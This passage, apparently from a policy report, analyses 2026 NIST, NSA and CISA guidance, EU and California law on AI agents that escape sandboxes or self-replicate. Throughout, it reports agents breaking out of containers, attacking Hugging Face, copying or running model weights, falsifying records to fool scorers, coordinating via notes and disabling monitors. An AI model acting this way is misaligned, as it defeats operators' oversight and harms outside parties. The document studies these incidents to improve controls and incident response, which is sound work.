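NIST's draft AI 800-2 comes closest to a common method. It contains voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. NIST opened it for comment in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Executive Gov, CAISI wants evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid overgeneralising. A laboratory following that practice would report the range of uncertainty alongside a result such as no successes in five runs.

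Researchers at Princeton responded that accuracy is not enough and that NIST should also make reliability an objective of evaluation. This is a strong point for agents with access to important systems, because one bad run can do damage even if the agent performs well on average.

A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. Many reports treat a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark as if it were its accuracy on all questions of that kind. NIST recommends statistical models that keep the two apart by estimating how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, such a model is:

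log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly. Analysts can then estimate how much the score would vary with a different set of questions. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks made up of questions rather than agent tasks. The method might suit escape tests, where difficulty also varies greatly between tasks, but 18 tasks are few for such an estimate.

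NIST's new testbed, AI Technology Evaluation, addresses the problem of leaked test tasks. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published in July, outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and the later phases have no dates. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test agents. Tasks are harder to keep secret when a closed model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt.

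In August, NIST announced another draft, which explicitly includes agents, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own needs. That is useful to the organisation, but two companies that each build their own assessment will not get comparable results.

Testing before release can only go so far. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, argue that controlled tests cannot account for real-world dynamics. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories:

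- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its service is consistent
- how well it serves the people who use it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- how it affects society at large

Most of the report describes gaps. Operators struggle to keep logs across distributed systems, identify deceptive behaviour and learn about other organisations' incidents. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods as being at an early stage, so a standard could require monitoring but could not yet cite a proven NIST method for it. NIST is also developing automated checks that run inside an agent's workflow and leave a record that other software can read.

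The ITU's contribution is at an earlier stage. ITU-T Study Group 17 lists a technical report, "Security evaluation methods for AI agent", which was still in development in June 2026. The group's next full meeting in Geneva is in January 2027. Another planned report covers how agents could exchange trust scores with confidence intervals. These scores will mean little until there is an agreed way to measure what they represent.

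### Requiring tests now or waiting

Waiting for validated tests has drawbacks, because agents are already in use and much of the evidence needed to validate a test comes from running it. OpenAI turned its own incidents into tests and found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. The evidence comes from one company studying its own models, but it exists only because OpenAI used the tests before anyone had validated them.

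A small test can also justify a requirement when the result is bad. If an agent escapes in five out of five runs, the true escape rate under those conditions is at least 55%, at 95% confidence. That is precise enough for an operator to know that the container is inadequate.

The main argument for waiting is that a pass could be misleading. If a harmonised standard included an escape test, a product could gain the presumption of conformity by passing a poor test. Developers would also have a reason to train models for the test scenarios, which could raise scores more than it improved behaviour. UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may leave outside evaluators too little time to check for cheating.

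Testing can itself cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and those that attacked outsiders in the UK institute's exercise were taking hacking tests. A standard that required many less experienced laboratories to run such tests could make these incidents more common unless it also set rules for the laboratories' sandboxes.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to pass marks than to testing. A standard could require developers to run tests and publish the model version, harness, instructions, token budget, number of runs, refusals and detected cheating, without defining a safe score. It could require stronger isolation if an agent escapes during a test, without permitting weaker isolation if it doesn't. A pass mark for ordinary use would need a study like OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, but one that examines escapes instead of warnings and is preferably done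 by someone other than the developer.

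## Controls and incident rules written for agents

Tests before release cannot rule out an escape, so operators also need rules for limiting agents and for responding when one goes beyond its task. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for this purpose, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. A September executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The practices, NIST's work on agent identity and the Berkeley profile's controls could interrupt many of the steps by which an agent escapes or replicates within its operator's systems, but they offer much less protection against a copy already running on someone else's computer.

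### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or the operator's measures for human oversight. It can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it need not affect an outsider. A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

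NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as violations of law or security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident.

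Before October, NIST's work on AI incidents had concentrated on cases in which the AI is the victim or target. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) linked the working definition that NIST shares with CISA to such cases. The new definition also covers events that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

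Suppose an operator tells an agent to repair a database. The backup is missing, so the agent leaves its container through a misconfigured shared folder and uses an administrator's login it finds on the host. Nobody told it to do this, and the operator had imposed the container as a limit. If the action is significant, this is a control incident, even if the agent repairs the database and damages nothing. If the host rejects the login, the event may be a near-miss.

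If the agent takes the same steps because an outsider planted instructions in a file it read, the event is a cybersecurity incident, even if the damage is the same. This is because the agencies treat actions that result from planted instructions, or from a backdoor someone built into the model, as instructed. The table applies the two definitions to these and other events.

| Event | Who directed it | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
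|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its sandbox unprompted and uses a login from the host | Nobody | Yes, if significant | Probably, because it violates the operator's security policy |
| An agent looks outside its sandbox but uses nothing | Nobody | Perhaps a near-miss | Possibly |
| A tester tells an agent to escape, and it does | The operator | No | No |
| An outsider hijacks an agent, which sends out confidential files | The attacker | No | Yes |
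| A criminal releases a worm that runs on an AI model | The criminal | No | Yes, for the owners of infected machines |
| An agent sends the police a false report | Nobody | Yes, if significant | Probably not, because it compromises no system |

The definition of a control incident covers sandbox escape and also the Irregular cases, in which Claude models went beyond the fictional target of their task without breaking out of a sandbox. The word "implicit" in the definition matters because few operators write down that an agent must not attack third parties.

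"Significant" is harder to apply. The agencies leave common severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria, so two companies could report very different numbers of incidents for the same behaviour. For the newest Claude models' behaviour in the Siren test, a company that counted every look outside the sandbox as a near-miss would report more than ten times as many events as one that counted only misaligned use.

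Excluding hijacking has a practical justification. Blocking the source of the planted instructions may stop a hijacking, while an unprompted escape requires the developer to examine the model. But responders often cannot tell the two apart when the first alert arrives. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or why it attacked. In both cases, responders therefore have to start by stopping the agent, preserving the records and revoking its access.

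OpenAI's agents left each other notes, and some acted on what they read. An agent that follows such a note is acting on an instruction, but not one from its operator. The definition also leaves open whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". Because the definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, treating the group as the source is more sensible. Otherwise, a control incident could count as an instructed action merely because the agents had passed messages to each other.

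### The ten practices

The document groups its practices into five phases. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the steps within each.

| Phase | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimal access, use machines for one run only, and allow only listed network addresses through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Set severity criteria, hold drills, accept reports from outsiders and work with external auditors |
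| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, host and network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test whether the monitors withstand attack |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, test environments, time-stamped logs and blocked actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials they accessed |
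| Recover | 7. Containment checks before restart | Rebuild from verified files and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those that were not the final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA |
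| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate |

The technical controls are based on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This fits the results of SandboxEscapeBench, where models found four routes that its designers had not intended. The agencies also recommend telling agents their limits, which takes little effort and worked well in the Siren experiment. They further recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which addresses the kind of shared login that let OpenAI's agents set up a message board.

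Operators need to define each agent's boundary before a monitor can recognise a violation. They can then place "canaries" outside the boundary. These are decoys, such as false logins, that no authorised agent has a reason to touch, so any use of one raises an alarm. Canaries suit escapes through unknown flaws because they can detect an agent outside its boundary even if the operator does not know how it got there. They will miss an agent that does not touch one.

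Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their test models because of the volume of data. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies caution in their guidance against relying on AI monitors alone. An agent could also use its output to attack the monitor that reads it, just as an outsider can use a web page to hijack an agent. The agencies therefore recommend treating whatever a monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor.

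People cannot read every record, but under the practices they should verify the key facts after an incident. Operators should also cross-check their findings with models from a different family than the agent's. Such models are less likely to share the agent's blind spots, although unrelated models can still make the same mistake.

Automatic shutdown matters most if an agent can replicate. In July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In Palisade's worst-case simulation, copies doubled about every 53 minutes, so one copy would have become about 75 in that time. Real copies would probably spread much more slowly, but the calculation shows why operators should stop the original agent without waiting for a meeting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also apply when a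 monitor fails or someone tampers with it, since an agent could otherwise disable its monitor and continue unobserved.

An automatic shutdown will sometimes stop harmless work. In a research test, this usually wastes some computing time. If an agent manages a hospital's appointments, the operator needs a way to keep managing them without it, so a shutdown policy that suits a laboratory may not suit a deployed product.

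The recovery practice is aimed at the kind of mistake OpenAI made when it repaired a server and resumed testing two days later. Leaders should approve a restart only when they are satisfied with the remaining risk, and operators should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which can make a replay difficult. Operators can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded actions through the new controls, but this tests only the known route, and OpenAI's agents later escaped through another flaw.

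If the incident happened during training, developers should also avoid recovery procedures that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, a developer might penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it leaving the sandbox. The model could learn to stay inside, but it could also learn to leave without triggering the monitor, and alerts would fall in both cases.

The preserved evidence helps investigators distinguish these outcomes, but prompts and tool records may contain customers' confidential information. Participants in the NIST workshop raised this conflict, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Companies therefore need to decide before an incident which records to keep and who may read them.

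External auditors could check these arrangements. Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than on established security firms. An audit of an agent's sandbox needs both kinds of skills, because a security firm may be better at finding an exposed network port and researchers who study AI models may be better at explaining why an agent used it.

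### Copied weights and unmonitored models

Practice 1.4 is the most relevant to self-replication. It advises operators to identify, map and restrict "persistence mechanisms", the ways an intruder keeps access after defenders detect the intrusion. NIST, NSA and CISA emphasize channels for copying a model's weights and for "unmonitored model inference", which means running a model where the operator does not watch it.

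Restrictions on copying weights interrupt the first step of replicating a closed model. An operator can store the weights on servers the agent cannot read and monitor for unusually large transfers.

Restrictions on unmonitored inference interrupt the third step, in which the agent starts the copy. They also cover cases in which the agent uses another model's weights instead of its own, as when Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights in Palisade's tests. A rule that banned only copying Claude's weights would not have covered this, but a check for unauthorised running models could have detected it.

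The operator can block downloads of open-weight models from the sandbox and limit the agent's access to GPUs, but both restrictions have limited reach because it cannot check every computer outside its own network. According to TechRadar, the practices call for a laboratory to revoke the credentials "under the organization's control". If an agent has started a copy of itself on a stranger's server, the server's owner has to remove it.

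The definition of a control incident also covers only some self-replication. It includes an agent that installs a copy of itself to avoid shutdown, because that action is uninstructed and undermines oversight, but not an agent that copies itself on a criminal's instructions, even if that copy does more damage. Reports collected under this definition could therefore show how often agents replicate on their own initiative, but they would undercount self-replication as a whole.

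### Identities for agents

An agent often needs a login to reach another computer. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets for managing agents' identities that NIST published on 27 October. Under these tenets, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved when the stakes are higher. The organisation should decide what the agent is allowed to do separately from the agent's own choice of what to try, and should record the agent's actions where it cannot alter them.

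These tenets mainly address escapes in which an agent uses a permission for a purpose other than the one it was granted for, and the second step of replication, in which an agent gains access to another computer. With separate identities, staff could have seen which of OpenAI's agents left notes on the message board and withdrawn one agent's access without stopping the others.

Making logins expire limits what an agent can do with a stolen one, but even a short time limit may not prevent replication. In Palisade's tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a login that lasts an hour could be enough for one copy, although the copy could not use that login the next day. Tying the login to a particular computer or task would be a stronger obstacle, because the copy could not use it from another computer or for another task.

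Stopping a "confused deputy" attack, like the one on the Five Eyes agencies' hypothetical purchasing agent, requires applying several tenets together. The access system must check on whose behalf the agent is acting, what that person or program may do, and whether a contract change is part of the current task, then use a fixed rule to decide whether to allow the change. If the agent makes that decision, an attacker only has to manipulate the agent to get the change approved.

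Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that an earlier NIST post warned against several shortcuts, including shared credentials, long-lived access tokens and too many requests for human approval. Excessive approval requests are a problem in many agent products, because someone who receives a hundred a day may approve the dangerous one out of habit. A standard should therefore reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo.

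NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully satisfy every tenet. Its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are a starting point. Companies that commented on agent security generally considered them necessary but incomplete, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST plans to test commercial tools and publish a practice guide with example designs.

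In a paper earlier in the year, NIST raised the question of whether an agent should keep one identity permanently or receive a new one for each task (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). A permanent identity makes it easier to trace an agent's behaviour over months. If the identity ends with the task, any surviving copy of the agent has no valid access. Operators could get both benefits by issuing temporary logins and keeping a permanent record that links them.

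Identity controls will not stop every copy. An agent that breaks in through a software flaw or an open port, as in Anthropic's Android test, may not need a login. An open-weight model that runs locally does not need one either.

### NIST's control overlay and incident guidance

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST was still planning its overlays for the use of single agents and of several agents together. The annotated outline it released for discussion that month was for an overlay on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast.

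An agent overlay would be most useful before a run starts. It could turn general advice such as "limit access" into settings an inspector can check, and so remove wrong settings and excessive privileges, two common openings for escape. It could also limit network routes and access to hardware to hinder replication. It would not stop an agent that exploits an unknown flaw in a correctly configured sandbox, unless it also required a second barrier.

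NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which summarises a May workshop and sets out plans to update SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A hijacked agent would belong mainly in Part A, and one that leaves its sandbox unprompted in Part B. Responders may not know at first which has happened, so the first steps should appear in both parts.

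This guidance is meant to interrupt the last step of replication, in which the agent keeps its copy running. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services. Responders also have to cut off the agent's permissions wherever it can use them. Without an inventory of agents, logins and connected services, they could spend hours finding out what the agent can still reach.

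The revision has no deadline. NIST issued SP 800-61 in 2004, a second revision in 2012 and a third in 2025, according to Nelson's history of the document. At that pace, agents will probably change a great deal before the next revision. The separate October practices avoid some of the delay, but they were written mainly for developers and evaluators, while the general guide is for every organisation's response team.

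### Controls that rely on obedience

The Berkeley profile advises organisations to treat highly capable agents as untrusted, contain them with several layers of protection, monitor them continuously and keep a way to shut them down. The layers are meant to interrupt an escape, while monitoring and shutdown should stop an agent before it copies itself or while it is setting up the copy.

The main objection in Stanford Law School's commentary on the profile is that controls built around a model may depend on the obedience they are meant to ensure. For example, an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it, and a shutdown command in the harness is not much more reliable if the agent can edit the harness.

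Claude Mythos 5 often reached outside its sandbox in the Siren tests after Anthropic had told it the limits, and OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records. These incidents are reason enough to reject any safeguard that fails as soon as an agent ignores its instructions, though they do not prove that agents generally resist shutdown.

Several companies asked NIST for a fixed barrier outside the model, and such a barrier is a partial solution. NIST's identity tenets take a similar approach, as does the advice in the key practices to keep monitors and logs beyond the agent's reach. A cloud host that can switch off the virtual machine can stop the agent even if the agent does not comply.

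This answers the objection about obedience, but the outer barrier can have flaws too. OpenAI's package service ran outside the model, yet agents gained administrator rights over it. An operator therefore needs a shutdown mechanism that an agent cannot reach even after taking over the sandbox and nearby services. Testing should include attempts to disable it. The agencies recommend such tests before deployment, but advise against using AI agents to run them where an unintended action could harm a critical system.

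A shutdown mechanism outside the model works only on machines the operator controls, so the Berkeley profile's layers are most valuable before the agent gains access to a second computer.

### Outsiders and missing identity records

The executive writing in TechRadar counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates that about half affected an outside party. The key practices are written mainly for those who train or evaluate agents, but none of these outside parties was doing either when it was affected.

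The document may also apply to companies that deploy agents, and NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. Advice to deployers would still have given the operator of Australia's Medicare portal little help, because the portal was not using OpenAI's agent.

Some of the practices do benefit outsiders. Developers should maintain a channel for outsiders to report suspicious activity, notify them after an incident, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. To an outsider, the event is an ordinary intrusion, and existing cybersecurity guidance still applies. But the outsider doesn't know what the agent was trying to do or whether it left copies or logins behind, and the developer may be the only one who does.

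Late notification can make this help much less useful. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, which would have left six days to save the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that one of its agents had breached three companies in May, and by then logs kept for 90 days would no longer have covered the breaches. Outsiders can protect themselves by keeping logs for longer, although storage costs money and the records may contain personal data.

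The article's other main criticism is that Practice 3.2 leaves out identity records. The practice lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor, but not the logins and permissions an agent uses to act on other services. The company that runs the agent might see that the agent sent a request, while the receiving service records which account the agent used and what changed. The agent cannot easily alter the service's record, so that record is useful evidence if the agent has falsified its own.

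The practices partly address this too, by recommending minimal access and the withdrawal of compromised credentials. They also refer to separate government guidance on protecting identity tokens, the digital passes that let software use an account, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's identity tenets, published 11 days after the practices, call for a tamper-evident record of each agent's actions. These measures cover much of what the article recommends, but the incident practices do not include identity as a monitoring layer. A future version could add it to practice 3.2.

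Mitiga may profit from stronger demand for security monitoring, but the argument for independent records does not depend on its interests. Such records also help with hijacking, which the definition of a control incident excludes. The receiving service logs the same unauthorised changes whether an outsider directed the agent or the agent acted unprompted, so responders can start undoing the damage before they know the cause.

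## Unsettled questions: thresholds, responsibility and binding force

The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, both apply to agents, but they fit the escapes of 2026 poorly. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about what should trigger a legal duty and whether duties cover models that a company only uses or tests internally. They also disagree about who is responsible when several companies supply parts of one agent, what the law can require for open-weight models, and whether voluntary texts are enough. Three US federal bills would settle some of these questions, but none had become law by 4 December 2026.

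### How current law reaches agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, although the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Two sets of rules therefore apply to most agents. The model's provider has to document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. The duties of the agent's provider depend on what the agent is for. In an example from *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same design that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

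The rules for models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

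### What should trigger a duty

Lawmakers could base duties on what an agent can do, what it tends to do, what it has access to or what it has already done. Current laws mostly use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. The threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. The European Commission can also designate other models, and their autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it does. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original version of the federal FRONTIER Act would base duties on what a system can do.

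A computing threshold lets developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. But it measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's ability to escape, and better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

Access is a better guide to what an escaped agent could damage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to first list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A rule based on access would cover coding agents, whose work the AI Act does not normally class as high-risk. Such a rule suits operators better than developers who sell the model to thousands of customers, because users can quickly change an agent's permissions and operators know what access they have granted.

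An observed tendency is harder to use as a trigger because it varies so much with test conditions. Treating advanced agents as untrusted by default, as Mallah proposed to NIST, is safer than waiting for a bad result.

SB 53 bases its reporting duty on incidents, and it recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury
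- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour

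The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and nothing published about it suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the last kind could apply. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify their records, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and whether that counts as deceiving the developer is debatable. SB 53 has a similar gap for self-replication. A developer would not have to report a model copying its own weights to a stranger's server unless the copying led to injury or catastrophic damage, or involved this kind of deception.

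Incident reports are useful for sandbox escapes, which the operator can usually end, but none will be filed unless the reporting threshold is set far below injury. They are a poor main safeguard against self-replication, because the copy may already be out of the developer's reach by the time a report is filed. Duties to isolate a model and protect its weights should therefore depend on the model's capabilities and apply before any incident.

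### Models that stay inside the company

Nearly all the known escapes of 2026 happened during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

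The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that one of the questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no infringement.

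The official's interpretation is awkward because a developer would have no duty under the Act to improve a weak sandbox until a model had escaped from it. The Commission has a stronger argument in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, because OpenAI sells a version of that model. That argument does not extend to a model that no customer ever uses.

The exemption makes sense because developers need to run dangerous tests to find out what a model can do, and they might run fewer if they had to meet all the requirements for a finished product each time. But a law could require secure isolation and incident reports during tests without imposing the other requirements.

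California already regulates internal use to some extent. Under SB 53, a large developer's published plan must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The law sets no minimum level of safety. The SAFE AI Act, one of the federal proposals, would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them internally. The bill would prevent escapes like those of 2026 only if it also led to rules for the evaluators' own sandboxes.

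### Responsibility when several companies are involved

Suppose that in 2028 a retailer in the EU uses an agent to screen job applications. A small software company wrote the agent's harness, uses another company's model and sells the agent under its own name. An outside laboratory tested the agent, and a cloud company hosts it. While searching for a missing CV, the agent leaves its container through a folder that the software company shared by mistake, finds a login and copies files belonging to another of the cloud company's customers.

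| Company | What it could have done | Position under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to stop at such limits and disclosed known failures | Has the duties of a model provider, and must agree in writing what information and technical help it will give the agent's provider |
| Software company | Corrected the shared folder and kept logins out of reach | Is the provider of a high-risk system and has most of the duties |
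| Testing laboratory | Looked for openings before the sale | Has no clear duty except under its contract |
| Retailer | Limited the agent's access and supervised it | Is the deployer, with its own duties, and is also responsible for applicants' personal data |
| Cloud host | Separated its customers better and noticed the intrusion | Arguably needs a written agreement too, as the supplier of a service the agent uses |

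AAIF's industry guide *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* distinguishes the provider, which puts the agent into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The duty to make written agreements comes from the AI Act's Article 25, whose amended text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The retailer's responsibility for personal data does not depend on how independently the agent acted, according to guidance from Spain's data protection authority cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

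In this case it is reasonable for the software company to have most of the duties, because it left the folder open. If the main cause had been the model's tendency to use whatever logins it finds, a small company could have done little. It could ask the model developer for help, but might lack the bargaining power to get a useful agreement. The Commission has opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report suspected violations by its provider, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

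If the retailer had instead bought a general office assistant and decided to use it for hiring, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the retailer with the main duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

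These value-chain rules cover only high-risk systems, so they usually wouldn't apply to a coding agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that the EU's general product safety rules probably don't cover software sold by itself. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover such software, but its purpose is to protect systems against attack. It cannot require that an agent do no harm to people in normal operation, and no other EU law requires this before sale.

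Supervision would also be divided in the retailer's case, with the AI Office overseeing the model and a national authority overseeing the agent. If one company had supplied both, the AI Office would oversee both.

Proposals for reform place responsibility at different points. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want to shift oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This gives developers a strong reason to improve their models and gives victims someone to sue. But if the liability were total, the model developer would pay even for harm made possible by the software company's open folder. A fairer rule would divide the cost according to what each company controlled. Courts could do this only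 if logs recorded how the agent got out and what it was trying to do.

Responsibility can also be unclear inside one company. The EU's code of practice requires a provider to assign four tasks: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these requirements and gives a checklist. The requirements address a weakness that OpenAI had in July, when staff knew that agents were exchanging messages but the leaders responsible for incident response did not. They do not settle responsibility between companies, so they do not address misunderstandings like the one that left internet access open in Irregular's tests for Anthropic.

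### High-risk agents whose behaviour changes after sale

A further problem is that the recruitment agent might need a new assessment if its behaviour changed. The AI Act requires a provider to assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a later change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* applies this rule to several kinds of change. An agent that chooses among documented tools or looks up documents does not count as modified if the provider foresaw and assessed this behaviour. Learning that alters the weights after sale may count as a modification. The hardest case is drift, where an agent's behaviour shifts without anyone deciding to change it, for example because it stores notes in a permanent memory or finds new ways to combine its tools.

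If the provider cannot trace the drift, it cannot tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed. It then cannot show that the agent meets the requirements for logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent with untraceable drift in the EU.

The reasoning is sound if the drift is untraceable, but it does not amount to a ban on high-risk agents. The paper recommends saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a limit. These records would make many changes traceable, but rare behaviour would still be hard to compare. If an agent exceeded its permissions in 1% of tasks when sold and in 2% a year later, the provider would need about 2,300 test runs at each date for an 80%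 chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The April 2026 paper also treats the high-risk requirements as already binding, but the EU has since postponed them. Legal 500 explains that when the requirements apply, they will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A retailer could therefore buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it for years while its behaviour drifted. The requirements would arguably never apply to that agent unless a court treated drift as a change of design.

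### Open-weight models

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers can withdraw a closed model from customers, but the developer of an open-weight model could suspend or shut down only the copies on its own servers, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

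Duties therefore have to apply mainly before release. A developer could test whether the model can escape or replicate once its refusals are removed. If it can, the developer can only delay the release or cancel it.

EU law gives open-weight models only limited special treatment. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence need no written agreement with providers of high-risk systems, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. So the developer of an open harness avoids a duty that the developer of an open-weight model still has. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

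Small models may also fall below the thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text:

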